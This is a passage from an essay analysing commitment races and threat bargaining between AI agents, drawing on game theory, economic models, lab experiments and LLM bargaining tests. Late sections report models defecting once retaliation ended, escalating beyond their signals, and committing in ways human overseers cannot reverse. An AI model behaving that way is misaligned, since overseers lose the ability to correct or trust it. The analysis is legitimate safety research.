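Stepping down helps only if both sides agree to do it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) describes a case in which one side prefers not to. An AI called Clippy is confident that another, called Friendly, will back down, and Clippy does not mind conflict very much. It reasons that if it agrees to step down, Friendly will no longer fear a ruinous conflict and will demand more. So Clippy opts out before Friendly has credibly committed to any demand.

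Suppose Clippy demands 70 out of 100 and thinks Friendly will yield nine times in ten. Even if a fight would leave Clippy with nothing, it expects 63 from staying out of the scheme. If joining turned each fight into a compromise worth 40 to Clippy and changed nothing else, Clippy would expect 67 and would join. But if it thinks Friendly would feel safer under the scheme and yield only six times in ten, it expects 58 from joining. Clippy may be wrong about how Friendly would respond, and DiGiovanni suspects that such confidence would usually be misplaced, but the scheme does nothing to correct the mistake.

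Friendly could try to reassure Clippy by committing to demand no more if Clippy joins than if it stays out. DiGiovanni thinks this may be harder to verify than most commitments, because Clippy has to know what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never arose. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, note that Yudkowsky's procedure protects both sides from the worst outcomes if both use it, but that he did not prove each would choose to use it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), expects that agents will join schemes of this kind only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. Exactly what assurance they would require is still an open question.

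## Whether the other side will adapt to a refuser

A refusal policy protects the target only by changing what demanders do. The calculations so far assume that a fixed share of demanders adapt to the target's policy and the rest are bound regardless of it. But demanders can choose whether to adapt, and they have much the same reasons not to as the target does.

A strategy is adaptive if it depends on what the other side has chosen, and fixed if it doesn't. A target that refuses every threat has a fixed strategy, as does one that refuses a fifth of them at random, or a demander that threatens everyone. A demander that first checks who would pay and threatens only them has an adaptive strategy. A commenter on Samin's post described a subtler adaptive strategy, in which the target refuses more often when the demander has accurately predicted its answer. This would give demanders a reason not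 to predict.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, treats this as a trade-off that agents can't escape. A driver in Chicken who always gives the best response will never crash, but the other driver can exploit this by going straight.

Suppose one target in ten is a refuser. A demander that commits without looking at its target's policy gains 5 on average, while one that looks first and leaves refusers alone gains 9. But targets that know the demander looks have a reason to become refusers. If more than half of them do, the demander averages less than 5 and would have done better with a reputation for never looking. So it has to estimate how many targets would change their policy because it looks, just as the target has to estimate how many demanders would change theirs because it refuses.

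### What a fair policy needs from others

The usual advice is to make a fair demand and refuse unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He argues that the policy would fully solve the problem only if nearly every agent capable of high-stakes bargaining adopted it, or if the other side could be relied on to give its best response.

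DiGiovanni sees no reason to be confident that the other side will make its best response to a refuser. An agent that uses the Fair Policy does not adjust it to suit the other side, because that would let others exploit it. The other side may reason in the same way. It may expect many agents to comply with any unconditional demand, and so make one for more than half. DiGiovanni does not expect this to be the norm, and he thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he objects to treating that as assured.

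Even very intelligent agents may end up in a clash that leaves both worse off, because the best strategy given what an agent knows can still turn out badly. The demander that commits without looking gains 5 on average, but ends up with −40 one time in ten. It may know this and accept the risk.

Updateless choice does not remove the difficulty. An updateless driver won't let his choice depend on the other's, since that would weaken his bargaining position. If both drivers are updateless, each chooses as though he couldn't see the other, as in ordinary Chicken with simultaneous moves. Like the blindfolded drivers, each goes straight if he thinks the other has less than about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. If one driver puts this chance at 2 per cent and the other puts it at 3, they crash. DiGiovanni accepts that open-minded updatelessness would save an agent whose only mistake was to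 overlook someone else's idea of fairness. But these two drivers crash because each bet wrongly that the other would swerve, not because either overlooked an idea of that kind.

### Punishing an idea of fairness

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Soto argued to Yudkowsky that a proposer can punish a responder for its standard of fairness. For instance, a proposer who thinks the responder deserves only $2 out of $10 could punish it more heavily the further the responder's standard is from $2.

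Yudkowsky denied that superintelligent agents would play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and the higher level gets $9. He expects them to act so that an opponent gains nothing by being more sophisticated than they are, and not to be tempted to try it themselves. If an opponent is stupid enough to compete for the higher level, he wrote, the agent refuses every offer below $9, and no level the opponent picks makes any difference.

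Soto agreed that a superintelligence could do this, and that most of them might, but asked why it was likely. The principle that nobody should gain by being the more sophisticated party is itself an idea of fairness, and agents could disagree about it just as they disagree about how to divide $10. For instance, a newly built superintelligence might believe that most others will simulate it and adapt to what they find, and would then want to be stubborn. Soto also pointed out that the refuser loses the $1 it could have had, and may have missed the chance to get a few other players to give way by being more aggressive itself.

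Yudkowsky is right that a proposer gains nothing by threatening a responder that it knows will never give in. But he doesn't show that the proposer will know this, or that such responders will be common enough for proposers to expect one. When the proposer guesses wrong, a refuser loses only $1 in the ultimatum game, but in the running example it loses 90 more than if it had paid.

A commenter on Soto's post tried to build the refuser's stance into a program. Alice and Bob each write a program to play Chicken for them. The programs first try to agree on a joint plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If that fails, Alice's program goes straight often enough to keep Bob's average payoff slightly below what her plan would have given him. The commenter argued that Alice should treat her choice of decision theory as a move in the game. If it makes her always swerve against a program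 that is bound to go straight, Bob will submit such a program and make sure she can see it. Soto sympathised, but asked why Alice's persistence should make Bob accept her idea of a good plan, when he might instead start punishing ideas too far from his own.

### Exploited, or only harmed

Kokotajlo proposed a defence that does not need a new decision theory. An agent could choose by expected consequences as usual, but test whether each action amounts to being exploited and reject any that clearly fails. Opponents might look for forms of exploitation that the test misses, perhaps by simulating the agent many times. Kokotajlo thought the test could count anything found this way as exploitation too, so the agent would be vulnerable only to simulations it didn't know about.

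DiGiovanni doubted that this would work reliably. Potential exploiters can reason that they will lose bargaining power if they compromise, and can adopt their own constraint against being fair. He thought Kokotajlo's agent was relying on its opponents to adapt, just as an exploiter relies on its victims to.

Kokotajlo answered that exploitation means the exploiter benefits. Nobody can exploit a rock, or use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them. Others may still do nasty things to such an agent without gaining from it, which leaves the agent very unhappy but not exploited. In the running example, the target is in this position when it has lost 100 and the demander has lost 40.

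DiGiovanni accepted the distinction but pointed out that it makes it trivially true that a refuser is safe from exploitation, and that the hard part is avoiding exploitation without suffering too much harm. He also disagreed that a demander who carries out a useless threat must be an idiot, since the demander is keeping a commitment that looked profitable when it was made. But he thought such commitments would be rare, because only an agent with rather extreme values and little to lose would want to make one.

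Whether a demander commits blindly depends heavily on how much it would lose by carrying out the threat. In the running example, it would lose 40, so it commits only if fewer than one in five targets refuse. If it would lose only 2, it would commit unless more than five in six refused. A few demanders that lose little from conflict could therefore go on making threats even where most targets are refusers.

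By the end, the two largely agreed. Kokotajlo granted that a target that looks only at consequences should adopt his constraint only if it expects to meet few demanders who are already bound, and that the logic of the race does not guarantee this. (A target that values justice for its own sake might adopt the constraint anyway.) He suspected that various asymmetries favour fair and cooperative agents, but was far from confident that they are strong enough to remove the problem.

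### A demander that expected a different policy

The same disagreement came up again in 2026, after the Center on Long-Term Risk published its research agenda in April. The agenda proposes ways for agents to limit the damage of a conflict without first agreeing on what is fair. Samin commented that smart agents using logical decision theory should solve this without much trouble, and cited his post on proportional refusal.

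DiGiovanni restated Samin's argument that an agent with Samin's policy gets a fair split from anyone who gives a best response, and avoids total loss against anyone who doesn't. On this argument, the agent need not worry that others may commit first, because it would not be rational for them to commit to threatening an agent with this policy. DiGiovanni replied that this is true only of a demander who knows the policy. Another demander might have committed because he expected a different policy.

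If Bob thinks that one target in ten refuses, he expects to gain 5 by committing. He commits, then meets Samin's agent and wishes he hadn't. Samin's argument shows that Bob would not have committed with full information, which he didn't have. DiGiovanni also thought it debatable whether functional decision theory, as usually defined, tells an agent never to give in. If it doesn't, Bob has less reason to expect a refusal, even from an agent he knows follows that theory.

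Bob could correct his estimate through experience if he makes many small threats and can change his policy between them. After a few losses of 40, he would learn that refusers are more common than he thought. If he binds himself permanently before meeting anyone, he learns this too late to help himself or the target. There is therefore much more reason to expect demanders to adapt in repeated dealings than when they make a single large commitment early on.

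### Whether capable agents will reason alike

If nearly all capable agents bargained the same way, it would matter much less whether they adapted to one another. Yudkowsky has long expected something like this. He developed timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who know each other to be rational would have to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommends the same doubt about the commitment race argument, especially when it implies that the agent with less computing power should win.

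A commenter answered that the Prisoner's Dilemma is an easier case because the players' positions are the same, so mutual cooperation is the natural goal. Even there, a player could submit a program that uses a biased coin, and so insist on an outcome only slightly better for the other player than mutual defection. When the players' positions differ, several outcomes may look fair. DiGiovanni similarly distinguishes bargaining, where agents want different outcomes, from problems where they want the same outcome and only need a way to reach it. Greater ability will help them find that way, but in bargaining the obstacle is another agent whose abilities may be growing too.

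More intelligent agents will find more reliable ways to coordinate, but also cleverer ways to get a bit more for themselves. Soto compared this to Go, where a machine that improves becomes more likely to beat a human but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. The first kind of progress may still be faster than the second, but Soto regards that as an additional assumption that needs its own defence.

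DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that agents will converge. They may face important bargains long before they are as capable as they could be. Even if they all use the same decision theory, they may model the situation differently, notice different evidence, or use different shortcuts where the full calculation is too hard. There is also no single best way to bargain for them all to discover, because what works depends on the other agents they meet. An agent that has dealt mostly with agents that give in will have learned to ask for more than one that has dealt mostly with refusers.

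Competition might remove some of these differences. A commenter under DiGiovanni's post argued that agents who consider only what their acts cause must either commit to acting as logical decision theory recommends or end up with fewer resources. DiGiovanni replied that competition favours agents whom others treat well after observing them, but does not favour refusing a threat from someone who could never have observed the refuser. He added that some reinforcement learning algorithms, which train an agent by rewarding it, evidently select for agents that consider only what their acts cause.

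Soto thinks selection can work against both agents that fix their strategy early and agents that always adapt. Fixing a strategy early is a risky bet, and he compares an agent that does so to a gambler who maximises expected wealth and so tends to be ruined sooner than one who limits his stakes. But an agent that always adapts may lose most of its resources to those who exploit it. In the running example, a target with 200 units would run out after two clashes if it always refused, and after twenty payments if it always paid. Whether refusing or paying makes the units last longer depends on how many demanders the refusals deter.

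A little evidence comes from people. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post knew of groups who had locked themselves into punishing each other because they were coordinating on slightly different principles. They had been trying to be rational, and some had drawn on research into how ideal agents should decide. These are anecdotes, and superintelligent agents may do better, but the groups' conflicts resemble the failure Kokotajlo imagined for his two AI systems.

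### What might break the symmetry

Even if neither side can count on the other to adapt, a side making a fair demand may have better reason to hold firm, because more counterparts will accept it. When two players divide $10, one who insists on $5 can agree with anyone who will take $5 or less, while one who insists on $7 needs someone who will take $3. Insisting on $7 does better only if more than five in seven of those who would take $5 would also take $3. DiGiovanni adds that evolution tends to favour symmetric ideas of fairness, but he also thinks possible minds vary so widely that some may still find it worth the risk to ask for more.

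This advantage is smaller when one player threatens another than when two players divide a pie. A player who asks for half the pie usually gets it, whereas a demander who makes no threat avoids conflict with every target but gains nothing by doing so.

Targets can also protect one another, as a commenter on Samin's post suggested. If demanders can't tell targets apart, enough refusers will make it unprofitable to threaten any target. But each target would rather let others refuse, since a refuser still loses 100 whenever it meets a demander that is bound to its threat regardless.

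Demanders can also gain by acting together. Once 11 in 100 are bound regardless, targets do better by paying than by flatly refusing, and then the other 89 can collect as well. So a population with many refusers will tend to stay free of threats, and one with many bound demanders will tend to go on paying. This gives each group a reason to establish itself first, much as single agents have a reason to commit first.

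Kokotajlo argued that an agent has a strong incentive to make aggressive commitments if it is confident that others will adapt, but that the incentive reverses if it expects many of them to have defences. Threats then waste resources and start fights, and may lead others to gang up on the agent that made them. He also thought that agents who understand the race to commit have a reason to stop being purely adaptive, and that neither animals nor AI systems are likely to start out purely adaptive unless someone builds them that way. They will usually have learned or inherited some defences, such as the anger that makes people seek revenge.

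Refusers may not be common, however. Kokotajlo himself pointed out that experts asked today to define rationality would probably describe an agent that makes the best response to what others do, and developers might build AI systems on that pattern. Such systems would be easier to deter from making demands, but also easier to threaten. Another commenter thought people are rather bad at resisting threats, since governments often negotiate with terrorists and many people give in to empty threats of hell. AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might be no better.

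Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem, because governments suppress it. This is somewhat reassuring about how things may turn out, but a third party is preventing the threats, and the targets would still pay. Agents with no government above them would have to create one or rely on their own policies.

The two sides' decisions may also be linked if they reason alike. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post found a remark in an old forum discussion that an agent using timeless decision theory can't always gain by thinking less before it commits, because its opponents may then decide to think less too. Suppose a demander believes that 5 per cent of targets are refusers, and so expects to gain 7.5 by committing blindly. If it also sees more than about a 16 per cent chance that the target is reasoning just as it does,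 and will bind itself if and only if the demander does, it does better not to commit.

The link also works against the target, and more strongly, because the target loses more in a clash. Suppose that 5 per cent of the demanders whose decisions are not linked to the target's are bound regardless. Flat refusal is then better than paying only if the chance of facing a linked demander is below about 5 per cent. Proportional refusal raises this limit because fewer threats end in a clash. So a belief that others reason alike may restrain both sides, but it can lead the target to give up flat refusal before the demander gives up threats.

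Dai doubted that any of this would produce a clean solution. He thought agents might plausibly keep trying to win commitment races by being as clever as they can, making the best commitments they can find as quickly as possible while limiting the risks, or might end up with a messy mixture of racing, trading and cooperation. Kokotajlo also expected this, but thought that agents that deserved to be called rational would probably handle it better than people do.

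## What happens when neither side can yield

If targets and demanders both have reasons to stop adapting to each other, some demanders who can't back down will meet targets who can't give in. Such clashes could happen almost never or nearly always, depending on what each side believes about the other and how much loss either could avoid by giving way.

### Fixing a strategy as a game of Chicken

Each side can fix its strategy or adapt to what the other has chosen. A fixed target refuses every demand, and a fixed demander carries out its threat after any refusal. To fill in the table, suppose that when both sides adapt, they toss a coin to decide whether the target pays the 10, so it loses 5 on average. (The target's payoff is first in each cell.)

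| | Demander fixed | Demander adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Target fixed** | −100, −40 | 0, 0 |
| **Target adaptive** | −10, +10 | −5, +5 |

This is a game of Chicken with unequal payoffs, since each side does best to fix its strategy if the other will adapt, and to adapt if the other's strategy is fixed. In one stable outcome, the target refuses and the demander leaves it alone. In another, the demander insists and the target gives in.

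The assumption about the coin toss matters. If the target lost nothing when both sides adapted, fixing its strategy would gain it nothing against an adaptive demander and lose it 90 against a fixed one. The target would then have no reason to fix its strategy, and the demander could fix its own and collect the 10.

In another stable outcome, both sides randomise. The demander fixes one time in 19, which leaves the target indifferent between fixing and adapting, and the target fixes one time in nine, which leaves the demander indifferent. They then clash once in 171 meetings. On average, the target loses about 5.3 and the demander gains about 4.4, each slightly worse than if both had adapted.

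Raising the threatened harm to 1,000 makes clashes rarer in this outcome. The target will risk fixing its strategy only if fewer than one demander in 199 is fixed, and the two sides clash about once in 1,800 meetings. The target's average loss from clashes stays at about 0.6 per meeting, because each clash is ten times as harmful but happens about a tenth as often.

### Two reasonable bets and a certain clash

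These low figures assume that each side knows how often the other fixes its strategy. Suppose instead that each has dealt with 20 counterparts, of whom 19 adapted, and so is 95 per cent sure that the next one will adapt. The target expects to lose 5 by fixing its strategy and 5.25 by adapting. The demander expects to gain 7.5 by fixing and 4.75 by adapting. Both therefore fix their strategies and are certain to clash, although each thought the chance of a clash was only 5 per cent.

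The target and the demander have each made a reasonable bet that turned out badly, like the two updateless drivers who crashed. The target's choice was close, since it would have adapted if it had been only 94 per cent sure. The demander would have fixed its strategy at anything above 89 per cent. Clashes are therefore more likely to come from overconfident targets than from overconfident demanders, because a demander can be wrong by more before its bet stops looking worthwhile.

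In a mixed population, the clash rate falls between these cases. If targets and demanders meet at random, and half of each group are confident enough to fix their strategies, a quarter of meetings end in a clash. The two sides together then lose an average of 35 per meeting.

A clash is so bad for both sides that almost any settlement would be better for each of them. In the running example, the target would be better off paying 99 than clashing, and the demander would be better off receiving nothing. That leaves a wide range of settlements to disagree over. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni considers a "mock fight" deal, in which the two sides divide what is at stake according to each side's chance of winning a real fight. But one side may suspect the other of bluffing about its chances and have no way to check. And if fighting is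 bad enough, each side can truthfully say that both would be better off if it got everything than if they fought.

### Two refusers with different standards

Two sides can clash even when neither is a bully. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo suggests that his two AI systems might rely on different textbook rules for fair division. One treats any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain.

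The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions agree when the players' positions are the same, but often differ when they are not. Suppose two players divide a pie. The first values its share *x* in proportion to its size, while the second gets less out of each extra slice and values its share at √(1 − *x*). The Nash solution maximises *x*√(1 − *x*), which gives the first player two-thirds of the pie (0.667). Each player could gain at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets *x* equal to √(1 − *x*), which gives the first player 0.618.

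Each player claims what its own rule allows it and refuses to take less.

| First player's rule | Second player's rule | Claims | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | 0.667 and 0.333 | 1.000 | Agreement |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 and 0.382 | 1.000 | Agreement |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | 0.618 and 0.333 | 0.951 | Agreement, with some left over |
| Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.667 and 0.382 | 1.049 | Clash |

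Players with different standards clash only when each holds the standard that favours it. If players picked their standards at random, this would happen a quarter of the time. It would happen more often if players tended to find the standard that gives them more to be more convincing.

When the two players clash, a disagreement over 5 per cent of the pie destroys all of it. The first player could have avoided this by giving up about 7 per cent of what it thought it deserved, and the second by accepting an outcome about 7 per cent less valuable to it. But each has a reason to hold firm if it thinks the chance of the other also holding firm is below about 7 per cent. Proportional refusal would save about 93 per cent of such deals. Kokotajlo's AI systems lose the pie and also end up at war.

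### Locking in before the other side can check

Agents that would yield to a commitment they could see may still clash if verifying one takes time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before finding out that the other has done the same.

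The risk of a clash depends on how long verification takes compared with how spread out the commitments are. Suppose verification takes a week, and each system would drop its plan if it saw that the other had already locked in. If each picks a random moment within a year, the chance that they lock in less than a week apart is about 4 per cent. If each picks a random moment within the first four weeks, the chance is about 44 per cent. A race therefore makes clashes more likely by bringing the commitments closer together, even if nobody becomes more aggressive. Faster verification lowers the overall risk only if verification time shrinks by a larger proportion than the period in which the systems commit.

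*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people more reason to delegate them to AI agents. If both sides have made such commitments, human overseers might notice the clash but be unable to call it off, because each side had to give up that power to be credible.

Kokotajlo also considered the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. He replied that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people, and may not expect to live among other powerful agents who would exploit a reputation for weakness.

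### How often rational bargainers clash in economic models

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which two people divide a surplus and each can try to commit to a share before knowing what the other will do. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) presented the first formal model. In that model, as described in Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), the bargainers announce their demands without knowing how large the penalty for backing down will be. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer privately learns their own penalty and decides whether to stick to their demand or accept the other's offer. If both stick to their demands, they get nothing.

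Crawford found that bargainers can usually avoid disagreement when backing down is likely to hurt them badly. When this is unlikely enough, every stable outcome involves some risk of disagreement. A bargainer who expects the other to be stuck has little to gain by asking for more than the other's demand leaves, but has good reason to try if they expect the other to be free to back down.

In Dutta's simplified version, backing down costs a bargainer either nothing or more than the whole pie, and the chance of the high cost is *q*. Suppose *q* is 20 per cent and both ask for half. If one asks for 60 per cent instead, it averages 52.8 per cent of the pie, because the other can usually back down and both are stuck only 4 per cent of the time. So an equal split is not stable. Dutta constructs a stable outcome in which each asks for (1 + *q*)/2, here 60 per cent, which is also the demand in the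 Center on Long-Term Risk's example. In 64 per cent of cases both back down and split the pie equally, in 32 per cent only one is stuck and gets 60 per cent, and in 4 per cent both are stuck and get nothing. Each averages 48 per cent of the pie.

In this outcome the bargainers lose the pie with probability *q*², and some disagreement is unavoidable whenever *q* is below one half. If *q* is 90 per cent, each asks for 95 per cent of the pie, and they lose it 81 per cent of the time. With commitments that firm there may also be peaceful outcomes, but nothing in the model guarantees that the bargainers will reach one. The demander's deposit in the running example is a firm commitment of this kind.

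The risk of disagreement depends heavily on the assumption that the penalty for backing down is either nothing or more than everything at stake. Dutta also considered penalties that could fall anywhere in between, and that both sides learn almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. Disagreement then disappears if both sides face the same penalty, or if their penalties are independent and tend to be high enough. This is because a bigger demand leaves the other side less to gain by conceding, which makes it more likely to stick to its own demand.

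*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, committing has a small cost, and the commitment then holds with a fixed probability *q*, whatever the demand. If *q* is less than one, ruling out strategies that are always worse than some alternative leaves only one outcome, in which both bargainers try to commit to the whole pie and conflict occurs with probability *q*². Each tries because the other's attempt may fail. If the other's attempt succeeds, a bargainer loses almost nothing by having tried, since the other would have taken everything anyway.

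If commitments never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them, one side gets everything, and in the third, conflict is highly likely. In an earlier working paper, *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded that the only real alternative to costly conflict was to give one side authority over the other.

Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates why nobody in this model commits to a moderate share. If the bargainers split the pie equally when neither commits, committing to half or less is pointless, because staying flexible does at least as well and costs nothing. The remaining commitments are to more than half, and any two of those clash. A bargainer who commits to 70 per cent gets 70 per cent if the other is flexible and nothing if the other has committed. If it instead committed to the whole pie seven times in ten and stayed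 flexible the other three, it would average 85 per cent against a flexible opponent, do no worse against a committed one, and bear the cost of commitment less often. The same reasoning rules out every demand short of the whole pie.

Suppose committing costs 1 per cent of the pie. In the outcome where both sides randomise, each commits 98 per cent of the time, they clash 96 per cent of the time, and each ends up with an average of 1 per cent of the pie. In the running example, randomising led to a clash in fewer than 1 per cent of meetings. The rates differ because a bargainer who faces a demand for the whole pie saves nothing by giving way, and so may as well fight, while a target that faces a demand for 10 saves 90. A demander that leaves its target something to lose is therefore much less likely to meet a refuser, provided that targets know what they face.

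Dutta doubted that commitments work the way Ellingsen and Miettinen assume. A device that forces someone to stick to a demand is easy to imagine, but it is harder to see why a bargainer would have to back down with some fixed probability, whatever the other side did. If both had asked for everything and one backed down, the other would rather stick to its demand.

Both models treat a clash as final. Ellingsen and Miettinen later let commitments lapse at random, after which bargainers can make new ones. The two sides start with incompatible demands and hold out until one commitment lapses, so they lose time instead of the whole surplus. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the final terms. A deposit that the demander forfeits only after a year of stalemate might fit this model, but a threat carried out as soon as the target refuses would not.

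Repeated dealings can also make demands more moderate. In Pei's model, the same two bargainers divide a new pie in every period. If neither commits, they follow the most recent division, so each division sets a precedent. When the players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are stable outcomes in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period. Each commits because staying flexible would tempt the other to take everything and set a damaging precedent. The commitments don't clash, because each player claims only half. But Pei shows only that such outcomes exist, not that players would find them, and precedents have no time to matter when there is only a single large threat.

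Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* connects commitment more directly with fairness. In this later model, the penalty for conceding depends on the demands, and bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once. As the penalty becomes very large, the model predicts a single division, which matches the Kalai solution, another standard rule for fair shares. So competing commitments might lead bargainers to a standard of fairness, at least when they know each other well. That may not apply to Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which made their commitments years before they met.

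*Commitment and conflict in multilateral bargaining* (2020) finds that when more than two parties bargain under a majority or supermajority rule, every stable outcome is efficient. Unanimity is especially damaging when there are many parties, because they can no longer sustain compatible commitments. A majority can leave out someone who asks for too much, but under unanimity each party has a veto. A threat resembles bargaining under unanimity, since the target can't bypass the demander and deal with someone else.

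### Committed bargaining in the laboratory

People clash much less often than the more pessimistic models predict, at least when they can learn from experience. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), 288 students in Jena divided €12 in pairs. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. A third of the students played an ordinary ultimatum game. In another third, the responder could first commit to a minimum share. In the last third, both players could commit without seeing each other's choice. Nobody could revoke a commitment, and two incompatible commitments meant no deal. Each student played 16 rounds, with a new partner each time.

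Responders' commitments averaged about €6.45 across the two versions, and none claimed the €10 that a responder who could commit would have claimed if the students had cared only about money. A €10 claim would have left the proposer no better off than with no deal. Proposers also committed, although they had nothing to gain by it because they could wait and keep whatever the responder had not claimed. When both could commit, some commitments clashed in the early rounds. By the end, almost every commitment was for €5 or €6, and clashes had almost disappeared.

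By the last round, pairs in which both sides could commit were about 26 percentage points more likely to agree than pairs in the ultimatum game, where responders kept rejecting low offers. Responders earned about €6 in that round, compared with €3.60 in the ultimatum game, while proposers earned about the same in both. The responders' gain therefore came mostly from deals that would otherwise have failed.

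The students also had two possible standards of fairness, as Kokotajlo's AI systems did. Splitting the whole €12 equally gives each €6, while splitting only the €10 they gain by agreeing gives the proposer €7 and the responder €5. A proposer who insisted on €7 could not have agreed with a responder who insisted on €6. Most students settled on the simpler rule of €6 each, and the repeated rounds let them learn that others had too. Agents that bind themselves once, before dealing with anybody, cannot learn this way. An equal split may also be less obvious when the two sides value things differently. The students could lose only the deal itself, whereas the target in the running example loses ten times what the demander asked for.

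It is less clear whether people become more cautious when the other side can also commit. Chlaß and Miettinen found that responders committed to slightly less when proposers could commit too. They contrast this with a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders chose both a minimum share and a penalty for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to be credible, but many responders chose a smaller one. Responders also committed similarly whether or not they could see the proposer's commitment first. If that is typical, a visible commitment may deter a rival commitment less than the theory assumes.

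### How language models bargain

Recent tests give a rough idea of how current AI agents might behave. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games against one another and against programs with fixed strategies. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim a share at the same time and get nothing if the claims exceed the whole. When the models played one another, most claimed between 32 and 51 per cent on average. Anthropic's models averaged 32 to 41 per cent, so two of them would usually have left something unclaimed. Most of the models also took few risks. These agents seem more likely to ask for too little than to clash.

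Their behaviour varied much more in games of cooperation such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 1.5 per cent. The rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across successive generations of OpenAI's small models, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. An agent that predicted a new model's behaviour from its experience with an older one could therefore be as badly wrong as the two sides that were each 95 per cent sure. Demands may be easier to predict than cooperation, since Affonso found that more cooperative models did not claim less.

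A record of good behaviour in repeated games can also be misleading. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds, but never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. The Claude Opus models still cooperated in about 56 per cent of final rounds. A single high-stakes threat is more like the final round than the earlier ones, because there is no later round in which to retaliate.

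*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which three models faced one another in simulated nuclear crises, describes behaviour closer to the commitments in Schelling's work. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 per cent of its games, Gemini in 71 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 62 per cent. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels, 70 per cent of the time, it went further than it had signalled, and at the highest levels it did so 60 per cent of the time. An opponent that had learned to trust Claude's signals early in a crisis would have underestimated how far it was prepared to go later, which is one way a demander or a target can end up in a clash it thought unlikely.

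Instructions can also determine whether a model adapts. Some prompts in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) told a model always to give in to highly effective threats and never to empty or silly ones. A model that follows such a prompt is an adaptive target, so a demander that knows about the prompt has a reason to make its threats effective by committing to them. If another developer's prompt told its model never to give in, the demander would need to know which model it was facing before it made its deposit.

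## Commitments that leave room to avoid conflict

An agent could make its commitment conditional on what the other side has done, or agree in advance to make any clash less harmful. Ideally, a target would keep the protection of refusal, avoid the loss of 100, and not need to hurry. Most of the proposals achieve some of this, but nearly all have a deadline of their own.

### Refusing "unless"

The simplest conditional policy is to refuse threats unless the demander is already committed, but this gives demanders a reason to commit first. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes the same difficulty for two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource. Each could promise to drop its demand if it found that the other had locked in an incompatible one. But each may decide not to make this promise because it expects the other to exploit it by demanding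 more.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post was more hopeful about conditional commitments. The commenter argued that early commitments go wrong when an agent has a false picture of the world, so the agent could make its commitment depend on that picture and add exceptions for agents it has not yet thought of. Others would then have a reason to correct its mistakes. Kokotajlo replied that the agent still has to choose the exceptions, and might not think of the right ones for a very long time. Before then, it might realise that a certain type of agent will threaten it regardless, and if it chooses by consequences, it will make an exception for that type. It therefore still has a reason to settle the matter early, while it knows too little. The commenter thought that only humans and badly built AI systems would make such an exception, and that updateless decision theory has to solve this problem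 anyway.

Another commenter suggested committing to a procedure instead of to terms. When two agents met, they would use what they had learned by then to agree on a picture of the world, then apply a standard rule such as the Nash solution. This lets them keep learning after they commit, though they still have to agree on which rules are acceptable. Kokotajlo thought the idea might be reasonable but asked about otherwise cooperative agents that didn't want to settle on a shared picture. He was also wary because other commitments had seemed good to him and turned out to be dangerous. The commenter then proposed an exception for any case where the other side's reasons convinced a trusted "deliberation module". Kokotajlo liked this, as long as the module reasoned from general principles. If it chose its answer by the consequences, it would give in to threats like any other agent that decides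 that way.

The other side may not leave an agent time to reconsider. A third commenter imagined a car buyer who withdraws an offer if the seller spends more than ten steps of computation on it. The seller can then use only answers it worked out beforehand. Similarly, if others simulate an agent for only a hundred steps, they won't find out that it recognizes its mistake at step 101.

### Putting off thoughts about hostile agents

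Kokotajlo suggested a more modest early commitment. The agent would not think in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it had found and adopted a bargaining strategy with good properties. This eases the choice between a policy chosen early in ignorance and a later one that others could exploit, because the agent can keep learning about everything else.

The agent has to decide on this early, before it learns much about the others. But this is a much smaller step than fixing a demand, so less can go wrong if the agent rushes it. A demander may still commit in the meantime. In the same discussion, DiGiovanni also favoured leaving the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable successors, but he wanted safeguards against clashes in place first.

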